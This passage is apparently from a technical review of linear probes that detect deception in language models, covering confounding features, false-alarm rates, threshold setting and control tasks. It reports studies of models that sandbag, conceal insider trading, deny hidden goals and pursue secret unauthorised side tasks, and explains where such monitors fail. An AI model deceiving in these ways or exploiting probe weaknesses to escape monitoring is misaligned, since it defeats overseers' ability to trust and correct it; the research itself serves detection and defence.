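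A 2024 study by Alex Mallen and colleagues comes closer to the right test. They fine-tuned models to answer untruthfully in certain contexts and trained probes in contexts where the models answered truthfully. According to the summary in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, middle-layer probes usually still gave the correct answer in the untruthful contexts, while later-layer probes sometimes followed the model's output. The secret-bit game gave similar results when the prompt stated the bit. In the reward-trained Gemma model, ally-trained probes worked through layer 16 and reversed only in the later layers.

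A developer who has only honest examples should therefore try a middle layer before a late one. This may not be enough when the model has to work out the truth. In two models, honest examples were no longer enough to find the inferred bit by the layers where it became readable. In one run of the inferred game on Gemma 2 9B, the mixed-trained probe was perfect from layer 24, but the ally-trained probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer tested. Most of that range is close to chance, so the ally-trained probe's smaller training set may matter more here. An instructed Qwen2.5 14B model showed a clearer reversal at layer 40, where the ally-trained probe scored 0.285 and the mixed-trained probe scored 1.000.

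## What do deception probes respond to besides deception?

It is hard to get a model to deceive without giving it an instruction, a role or a motive, and honest training examples often lack all three. A deception probe could therefore learn several other features instead of deception. The early results were nevertheless strong. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained linear probes for Llama 3.3 70B on two simple datasets:

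- instruction pairs, in which the same true statement follows an instruction to be honest in one example and an instruction to be deceptive in the other
- short role-play scenarios, in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested the probes on more realistic deception by the same model, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging), and found AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces one result, in which a probe trained on the instruction pairs scored 0.963 on role-play. Topic and wording can't easily explain such scores, since a list of scientific facts has little in common with covering up an illegal trade. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged the probes too weak to be a robust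 defence.

Every statement in the instruction pairs is true, so the label matches both "the instruction asks for deception" and "the response disobeys the instruction", since a true statement disobeys an instruction to deceive. Disobedience here is the XOR of "the instruction asks for deception" and "the statement is false". A probe that learned disobedience would flag a model for telling the truth when instructed to lie, and would miss a lie the model was instructed to tell. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left out the last five tokens of each statement, which makes disobedience harder to learn, because a fragment such as "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false.

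### The choice of instructions

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of this recipe matter by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of instructions, the set of true statements, the layer and the choice of response tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, and each of the other three factors explained less than 3 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 percent.

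With the default instructions, the AUROC on ten test sets ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average to 0.721. Using each test set's own results to choose the best pair of instructions for it raised the average to 0.797. Part of this gain was real, because when Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe using half of a test set, it also ranked first out of 16 on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

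The instruction is the only difference between the two classes in the training data, so changing it changes what the probe learns, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The result therefore doesn't require the paper's explanation that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement.

The default probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

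That would be a true combination of features, the same one that the instruction pairs fail to rule out. The score of 0.374 fits this explanation. It comes from a test in which the model is under pressure to lie in both the honest and the deceptive examples. A probe that detected only the pressure should score about 0.5, or higher if stronger pressure produces more lies. But one example and one low score are weak evidence, and no experiment in the study varied the role and the truth of the answer separately. A single feature such as "this is invented" is enough to explain the probe's response to fiction.

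*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests that single features may explain some probe failures, though it did not test for combinations. The study used a language model to judge, from example texts, which principal components of the activations looked like general directions for deception. A probe restricted to those components closed 78 percent of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on insider trading, but only 25 percent on sandbagging. The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of its training data.

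### Style and textual clues

Changing the writing style of responses can help show whether a probe reads combinations of features. If every response in a test has the same style, any direct effect of the style is roughly the same for each response and can't change their ranking. If the AUROC still falls, the style may have made the signal weaker or noisier, or the probe may be reading a combination of style and deception. A weaker signal only lowers the AUROC towards 0.5, so a score far below 0.5 needs another explanation. It could be a combination, or some other feature that is negatively correlated with deception in that test.

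*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of this kind on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on ordinary data, but their performance collapsed under eight changes of style. According to a summary of the paper, the styles included pirate speech, slang and sarcasm, and the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model. When the training data included four of the styles, probes for these two models scored 0.979 to 0.983 on the other four.

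The repair shows that the information was still linearly readable in unfamiliar styles, so the original training data were too narrow. It doesn't show whether the original probe had learned a product of deception and style, which training in a single style can't rule out. An average of 0.485 could come from near-chance scores in every style, or from good scores in some styles and reversals in others, and only the second pattern would suggest that the probe had learned such a product.

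The same study ruled out only one feature, the model's uncertainty about its next word, which deception might increase and a probe could detect. Removing the part of the probe scores that this uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

The results in the summary also suggest that the probes detect a single feature, the instruction to answer truthfully or falsely, rather than whether the answer is false. The labels came from that instruction, which was in the system prompt, and the model may have answered correctly in 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples. A probe for false answers would treat those examples like honest ones, which would limit its AUROC to about 0.80 to 0.86, well below the score of 0.998.

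In other cases, probes respond to text that gives the behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging, flattery of the user, and bias. Removing tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt that requested it or reasoning that mentioned it, lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text.

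A single feature, "the text mentions the behaviour", accounts for these drops. The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because it also changes the model. A model that has learned to sandbag without saying so may represent sandbagging differently, so the probe could fail even if it doesn't rely on textual clues.

The clearest case of a single confounding feature comes from a detector that reads text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a piece of text, instead of the model's activations. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on these embeddings and found that they had learned which model wrote the text. The classifiers caught 89 percent of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2 percent when both came from the same model. They could also separate honest texts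 by one model from honest texts by another.

### Lies that look more honest than the truth

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, collects lies that language models told for various reasons. Moustafa, Feser and Mai used four of its test sets in their follow-up on Mistral Small 3.1 24B. They trained seven types of probe at two depths, using the benchmark's training data plus 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a set of paired honest and dishonest chat responses. The table gives the AUROCs for logistic regression. The probe in the last column was trained on half of the test set itself and reads the model's activations after a follow-up question.

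| The lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the test set, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, on request, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last row is the most surprising. Most of the other probes also scored between 0.12 and 0.19 in that row, and Kretschmar and colleagues earlier found 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on the test set scored 0.95, so the two groups can be separated using the activations, but probes trained on other data rank them in the wrong order.

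Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a safety-driven denial as the inverse of a direct fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to detect proper behaviour, because the honest answer in ordinary training data is usually also the well-behaved one. Safety training discourages a model from offering hazardous knowledge, so a denial is closer to proper behaviour, and such a probe would rank it as honest. This explanation again involves only one feature, and the experiment can't distinguish it from a combination of dishonesty and a harmful context.

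A more flexible probe that could also multiply pairs of features averaged 0.42 over the four tests and two depths, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. Training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was not the best option on any of the four tests. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar gap with detectors they made by fine-tuning whole models on lies from 12 settings. These detectors scored about 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out.

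### Setting truth against three other features

The hazardous-knowledge result is a reason to test the other features directly. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with eight earlier probes, including two versions of one of them. They first collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in one of 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Harry Potter wizard. The first author checked by hand that the assistant's answers were correct and that the role's answers matched its beliefs.

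On Llama, most of the earlier probes separated the two kinds of answer well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the system prompt alone predicts the labels in this test, so the scores are weak evidence that the probes detect falsehood. To investigate further, von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller tests, each of which sets the truth against another feature:

- Likelihood: nearly all the earlier answers in the conversation are wrong, and each wrong answer earned a point, so the model now expects another wrong answer.
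- Persona belief: the system prompt says that a character named Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- Compliance: the correct sum is in the wrong kind of brackets and the incorrect sum is in the right kind.

The next table gives the AUROCs on Llama.

| What the probe's training data contain | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
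| True and false statements, plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs, Goldowsky-Dill's version | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, an earlier version | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
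| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe fails at least one test on Llama. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe scores better than the others on compliance, but probably only because its sign is wrong for these data. Its developers chose the sign from their own experiments, and with that sign it scored 0.196 on the role-play answers. With the sign reversed, it would score 0.044 on compliance, much like the others.

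The compliance scores are good evidence of a single confounding feature. One probe was trained on chats where the user asks the model to state a fact, so every true statement obeys the request and every false one disobeys it. The labels in this data fit truth, obedience, their AND and their OR equally well. In the compliance test, each answer is either true or obedient but not both. A probe that detects truth would score 1 on this test, one that detects obedience would score 0, and one that detects their AND or OR would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.105, which suggests that it detects obedience alone.

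Scores nearer the middle are ambiguous. The role-play probe's score of 0.393 could come from AND or OR, from a mixture of truth and obedience, or from a probe that barely responds to either.

Obedience depends on whether the answer matches the instruction. Some prompts in the test require square brackets and others require parentheses, so the shape of the brackets alone doesn't show whether an answer obeys. In that sense, the probes do detect a combination. But a model that has learned to follow instructions is likely to represent obedience directly, and if it does, a probe can detect it like any other feature.

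The likelihood test is less demanding than it may seem. The prompt includes the correct answer, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches it.

### The same answers after different prompts

The best evidence of a combination comes from a comparison in which von Klinski and colleagues changed only the system prompt. They placed the same two answers to each question after the persona's prompt in one version and after "You are a helpful assistant" in the other.

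A feature of the prompt alone affects both answers equally, so it can't change how a probe ranks them. A feature of the answer alone gives the same ranking in both versions. If changing the prompt reverses the ranking, the probe must be reading something that depends on the prompt and the answer together. These are the results on Llama for some of the probes:

| What the probe's training data contain | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | Both after the assistant's prompt |
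|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 |
| Instruction pairs, Goldowsky-Dill's version | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Instruction pairs, an earlier version | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

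The first three probes reverse, as we'd expect if they partly respond to the product of truth and the kind of prompt. This product represents whether the answer suits the prompt, meaning that it is true for the assistant or false for the persona. A probe that responded only to this product would score 0.5 in the first column of scores, where every answer suits its prompt, then 0 in the second and 1 in the third. The "Are you a helpful AI?" probe comes closest to these scores. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe follows the same pattern once its sign is flipped, scoring 0.804, 0.345 and 0.910.

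This is the same kind of product as the prescribed answer in the secret-bit game. Von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures partly to compliance and likelihood. That is compatible with this explanation, because a suitable answer is usually both more compliant and more likely. The model may represent suitability along a single direction, so the result doesn't show that the probes pick up arbitrary combinations like the Alice and Bob one.

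The earlier version of the instruction-pair probe is an exception, since it did better after the persona's prompt than after the assistant's. The DolusChat probe is also an exception, since its score changed little between the two prompts even though it had the worst score of any probe on compliance. A probe can therefore respond to a model obeying a formatting rule but not to a model obeying an instruction to play a role.

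On both Gemma models, the probe that scored best in the first test fell to about 0.2 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. On Gemma 4, this was the "Did you lie?" probe, which fell from 1.000 to 0.171. But the same probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests for Gemma 4. The claim that every earlier probe fails one of these tests is therefore true for Llama but not for Gemma 4.

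One possible explanation is that the "Did you lie?" probe tracks what the active persona would count as a lie. A flat-earther persona, for example, would be lying by its own standards if it said that the Earth is round. The persona-belief test would not reveal this, because it only describes Nora's belief and leaves the model free to disagree. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that further confounding features remain to be found. The results also fit a feature combination that matters only when the model fully adopts a role.

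### A probe trained on answers that break the rules

The new probe is also a logistic regression, and its training data are simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Each topic appears in three formats of equal weight:

1. The user asks for a fact, and the model's reply is a true or false statement.
2. The reply is instead a negated statement, which may again be true or false.
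3. The system prompt demands the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, it requires "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" labeled deceptive.

In the first two formats, truth and obedience always agree. In the third, they always disagree, and the model puts more than 99 percent of the probability on the false answer. The training data therefore contains all four combinations of truth and obedience, so truth is the only function of the two that fits the labels. The third format also varies whether the prompt calls for a falsehood, so the product of truth and that feature no longer fits them.

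The probe reads the activation at the special token that ends the model's turn. Reading this token instead of the statement's last one explains much of the improvement on the role-play answers. The change raised the plain-text statement probe's score from 0.628 to 0.900, but raised its compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. Adding the third format to the chat version then raised compliance from 0.105 to 1.000, and the score with both answers after the persona's prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. These gains came from a version without the chemical elements, so the extra topic did not cause them.

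Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove the same confounders they tested for, so the perfect scores on those tests are less impressive than they look. The role-play results are better evidence. The new probe's average AUROC was at least 0.900 on all three models, with or without a shared persona prompt, and no earlier probe matched that. However, the DolusChat probe scored higher on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the persona's prompt (0.934 against 0.900).

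Fictional characters were the hardest for the new probe. On Gemma 3, it scored 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models have learned these fictional worlds so well that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. If so, the probe partly responds to a combination of the claim and the world it belongs to, but the researchers did not test this separately.

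### Sabotage and hidden goals

Two papers from October 2026 report much better results than most of these tests. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes linear probes for deception by AI agents that use software tools. The probe for falsification scored 0.979, and a combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers scored 0.943. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts. The probes must therefore have used evidence of deception that another model could find in the transcripts, rather than the deceiving model's internal state.

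Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on FIBS, which contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation. True and false first answers each appear with both a true and a false reply to that question. Whether the reply "Yes" is a lie depends on the first answer, so the label is the XOR of "the first answer is true" and "the reply is yes". Neither feature alone can fit these examples, and the probes are meant to detect the combination.

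They then tested the probes on agents working on ordinary computing tasks. Some of the agents also had secret instructions to carry out a harmful or unauthorised side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible replies. The best AUROCs on two collections of tasks were 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

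The test counts the steps before an agent starts its side task as negatives, even though the secret instruction is already in the prompt. This is a useful control because a probe that detected only the instruction would give those steps high scores too. However, the text monitors had no access to the system prompt, while the activations could carry information about it, which may explain part of the probes' small advantage.

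The strongest probes in this study were nonlinear, but the linear ones often scored nearly as well. On most of the larger models, all four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of one another. The main exception was Kimi K3, where an average of linear probes from several layers scored 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the best nonlinear probes. On one of the two collections, performance was still improving as Hollinsworth and colleagues added the last of their training data, which suggests that broader data explain much of the difference from earlier probes.

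The researchers also tested lies that nobody could identify from the text. They asked eight models with hidden goals about the goal each one had and about goals it didn't have. The models denied every goal, and the researchers removed the models' written reasoning. The probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model with a hidden goal of doing badly at mathematics. In one comparison, two models denied the same goal but only one had it, and the probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

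This is hard to reconcile with the claim that probes depend on textual clues. The studies differ in their models, behaviours and amounts of training data, and only this one questioned the model directly, so we can't tell which difference matters.

Familiarity with the goal is still a possible confounder. A model trained to pursue a goal may react to any mention of it, whether or not the model lies about it, and "this goal is familiar from training" would have the same label as "this denial is a lie". The results for the mathematics model count against this explanation. That model had also been trained on its goal, but the probe did poorly on it until the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, when the AUROC rose to 0.93.

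The other result comes from a model that promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. The probe scored 0.997 for those users. For users on the free tier, it scored 0.75 and flagged only 2 percent of the denials, although the weights and the goal were the same. Whether the model has the goal depends on the combination of its training and the kind of customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal when it serves free users. If so, the low score would come from incorrect labels rather than a failure of the probe.

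In the hidden-goal test, asking the model whether it had lied worked about as well as using a probe. This method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and denying that it had lied. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for a nonlinear probe that was itself a small Transformer. The models would deny their goals in words, but their probabilities for the two replies still carried much of the same information.

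## How does this raise the rate of false alarms?

The usual way to choose a probe's threshold needs no examples of deception:

1. Run the probe on a set of ordinary responses that are almost certainly honest.
2. Sort the scores.
3. Put the threshold at the score that only 1 percent of these responses exceed.

This makes the false positive rate about 1 percent for responses like those in the set, but the rate may be very different for other honest responses. If a nuisance feature is constant in the set but changes when the probe is used, honest scores can move towards the fixed threshold.

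Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their probe's threshold using ordinary chat unrelated to deception. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of that chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses.

If a developer sets the threshold on 1,000 responses, only the ten highest scores lie above it, so the true false alarm rate on new responses of the same kind could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. A larger sample would narrow this range, but it wouldn't help with kinds of honest response that the sample lacks.

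### Honest responses that probes flag

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, describes several errors. The probe flagged honest confessions of earlier deception. Sometimes individual token scores looked reasonable, but averaging them gave the wrong result. The probe also flagged an honest response for no reason the researchers could easily identify.

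The probe responded far less to the ordinary chat, so Apollo Research suspects that it may partly detect text related to deception instead of actual deception. If so, the false alarm rate is higher than 1 percent for honest responses in conversations where deception comes up, which a monitor needs to handle.

Another of their probes, trained on role-play, was good at separating honest from deceptive responses in the test scenarios, but it did not separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat. A threshold low enough to catch the deception would therefore also flag much of the ordinary chat, and an AUROC computed only within the scenarios would not reflect these false alarms.

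Natarajan and colleagues' own probe flagged the fiction and the truthful Boeing answer, and they also cite two earlier findings. Levy found in 2024 that similar classifiers caught most lies but also flagged many other things. The classifiers seemed to separate recalling facts from tasks such as writing science fiction. Parrack and colleagues found in 2025 that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

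Long agent transcripts can also cause false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that general follow-up questions produced false alarms on long tasks, so for those tasks they asked the agent specifically about "a hidden side task".

### An illustration

In an invented example, honest and deceptive scores are normally distributed with means of −3 and +3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of −0.67 then gives a false positive rate of 1 percent.

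Suppose a nuisance feature changes and both means shrink to 0.6 of their original size. As derived earlier, this happens when the target is twice as salient as its XOR with the nuisance feature. The last column shows the results if the developer then resets the threshold using honest responses with the changed feature.

| | Before the change | After the change | After resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
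| Mean honest score | −3 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Mean deceptive score | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Threshold | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.53 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 13% | 1% |
| Deception caught | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.99999 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The false positive rate is 13 times as high after the change, but the AUROC only falls from nearly 1 to 0.995. The probe also catches nearly the same share of deceptive responses, because most of their scores are still far above the threshold. Resetting the threshold brings the false positive rate back to 1 percent, but the probe then misses one deceptive response in ten.

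Honest responses alone aren't enough to tell whether a combination caused the false alarms. If the nuisance feature had instead raised every score by 1.2, the mean honest score would also be −1.8 and the false positive rate would also be 13 percent. The two cases differ in the scores of deceptive responses, which fall if the probe has learned the XOR and rise if the nuisance feature adds to every score.

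Developers can remove the second kind of error by comparing the scores for two opposite replies, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, because taking the difference cancels anything the context adds to both scores. Taking the difference would not cancel the effect of an XOR, which has opposite signs for honest and deceptive replies.

### Thresholds on real traffic

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well thresholds for jailbreak detectors transfer from curated data to real users. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. One detector was a logistic regression probe, trained separately for each of four open models.

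The researchers first set the probe's threshold to flag 5 percent of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The same threshold flagged 12 to 26 percent of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The probe's harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts, which helps explain why Dolly prompts had unusually low scores. The researchers used only 200 prompts to set the threshold, but they estimate that chance would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9 percent.

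Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5 percent or below, but the average share of attacks caught fell from 77–95 percent to 40–71 percent, depending on the model. At a target of 1 percent false positives, the probe caught only 19–42 percent of attacks, although its average AUROC was 0.88–0.95. On one model, it had an AUROC of 0.968 for one family of attacks but caught none of them at that target.

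Deception probes can have the same problem. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the falsified transcripts at a false positive rate of 2 percent on neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent at a rate of 1 percent. If both groups of scores were normal with equal spread, as in the illustration, a probe with this AUROC would catch about 71 percent at the 1 percent rate, so detection on real scores can be much worse than the illustration suggests.

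The results were more encouraging for the two models that denied the same hidden goal. With a threshold set on data like the training data, the probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used caught 94 percent of the false denials and flagged 3 percent of the honest ones.

None of these studies shows how much feature combinations contribute to false alarms. Real users' prompts differ from curated ones in many ways, and a single feature such as length or tone could raise a probe's scores on its own.

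### When deception is rare

Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. Among 10,000 responses, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones. That is about 105 false alarms for each deceptive response it catches. If the false positive rate rises to 13 percent, as in the illustration, that number rises to about 1,370.

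A balanced test set hides this problem. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests honesty probes on equal numbers of honest and dishonest responses. On such a set, 99 percent of the alarms from the probe in this example would be correct, but fewer than 1 percent would be correct when one response in 10,000 is deceptive.

The false positive rate would have to be below 0.01 percent for half of the alarms to be correct. A developer would need tens of thousands of honest responses, with almost perfect labels, to measure a rate that low.

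### Choosing and labelling honest examples

The honest examples, or negatives, should include the kinds of honest response that are most likely to score high:

- **Talk about deception**, such as an explanation of a fraud or a confession to an earlier lie. In a related task, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious prompts had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction instead of harmfulness.
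- **Fiction**, in which the model invents things because the user asked it to.
- **Honest answers in character**, especially when the role gives the model a reason to lie, as in the Boeing example.
- **Honest mistakes**, such as wrong answers about events after the model's training data end. These help show whether a probe responds to falsehood or to lying.

It's best to measure the false positive rate separately for each kind of honest traffic. If a tenth of that traffic had the changed feature from the illustration, the overall rate would be only 2.2 percent, but that tenth would produce about 60 percent of the false alarms.

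False statements made during role-play are harder to classify. If a probe flags a model for claiming the earth is flat while playing a flat-earther, the flag is correct under von Klinski and colleagues' definition of lying, but it is a false alarm if role-play doesn't count as deception. If such answers make up 1 percent of traffic and the probe flags them all, the choice of definition alone changes the measured false positive rate by about one percentage point.

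Smith and colleagues give examples where even a careful reader may not know which label is right. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own posture and voice as if it were writing a story. The benchmark would label this response dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction.

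Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case the false claim was not a lie.

Other models say false things without trying to mislead anyone. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be making a biological weapon, then told the user it had done so deliberately to disrupt the plan. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may simply have learned an automatic response to the name.

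Researchers can get clearer labels by reading the model's written reasoning and labeling a response deceptive only if that reasoning includes a stated intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels a response honest whenever the model deceives without writing down its intention. If a probe correctly detects such deception, the detection is counted as a false alarm.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these problems by labelling knowing falsehoods instead of intentions. Their training data include only cases where the conversation or common knowledge establishes the facts. They still estimate that 0.74 percent of their labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of about 0.7 percent on these data, so the data can't be used to confirm a true rate of 0.01 percent.

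### What deployed systems do

Two reports from January 2026 describe probes built for commercial models, though the probes are meant to detect misuse by users, not deception by the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic usually set thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1 percent of a collection of real conversations, a tenth of the rate that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used.

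The final system in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* has two stages. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier that reads the text. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The paper reports that the system requires about 1 percent extra computation.

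A high false positive rate is tolerable in the probe because its alarms only trigger a second check. But the second check removes false alarms only if it makes different mistakes from the probe. If each check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest responses and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01 percent. If both mistake role-play for deception, they will still flag role-play. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it's better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms.

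In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) chose thresholds using a formula that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Their training data included harmless questions about computer security, but the data they used to choose the threshold did not. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens then flagged about 1 percent of ordinary requests, but 11 percent of short, harmless security questions.

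How a probe combines token scores also affects its false alarm rate. On harmless security conversations with several turns, a probe that averaged the scores flagged 8 percent, while a version that took the highest running average flagged 75 percent. However, the averaging probe missed 63 percent of the attacks spread over several turns, while the other version missed only 5 percent. The reported percentages suggest that there were only about 61 harmless conversations.

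Kramár and colleagues also used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8 percent of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

A second check on a probe's alarms is harder to design for deception than for harmful requests. A language model can often recognise a harmful request by reading it, but an honest model and a lying one can deny having a hidden goal in the same words. To check an alarm raised by such a denial, a developer would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as records of how the model was trained.

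## What can control tasks and selectivity tell us about a probe?

A probe can score well because the answer is easy to read from the activations, or because the probe memorised enough in training to work out the answer by itself. Researchers who use probes to study grammar in language models developed control tasks to distinguish these two explanations. In a control task, the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels from the same activations. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

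### Any labels can fit the training data

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a flat cut can divide a set of points into two labeled groups. His theorem assumes that the points are in general position, so that, for example, no three points in a plane lie on one line. For N points in d dimensions, the number of separable labellings is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the same 14 of 16 as for the corners of the square.

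If N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, the number of possible labellings. Marks trained his probes on 2,400 texts with activations of 5,120 numbers, so N was well below d + 1. Each training text gives one equation, w·h + b = the desired score, and 2,400 equations in 5,121 unknowns have a solution unless some conflict. A linear probe could therefore have fitted the truth labels, the XOR labels or random labels equally well.

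A linear probe can fit most arbitrary labellings even of large datasets. In 5,120 dimensions, it can fit about 99 percent of all labellings of 10,000 points, exactly half at 10,242 points, and almost none by 11,000. These figures assume that the points are in general position. Real activations may not be, in which case a probe can fit fewer labellings.

Testing on new texts solves this problem, because a probe fitted to coin flips will do no better than chance on new coin flips. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) includes such a check for probes that sort prompts into three classes by the evidence they contain. Accuracy on 13 models was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels, and averaged 0.332 after the researchers shuffled them. But almost any probe would pass this check, because shuffled labels contain no pattern to carry over to new examples. It mainly confirms that the test examples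 did not leak into the training set.

### A random tag for every word

Testing a probe on held-out texts does not rule out memorisation when the training and test texts share words. Suppose a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. It could learn to recognise individual words and memorise the usual tag for each, and so do well on new sentences even if the model represented nothing about their grammar.

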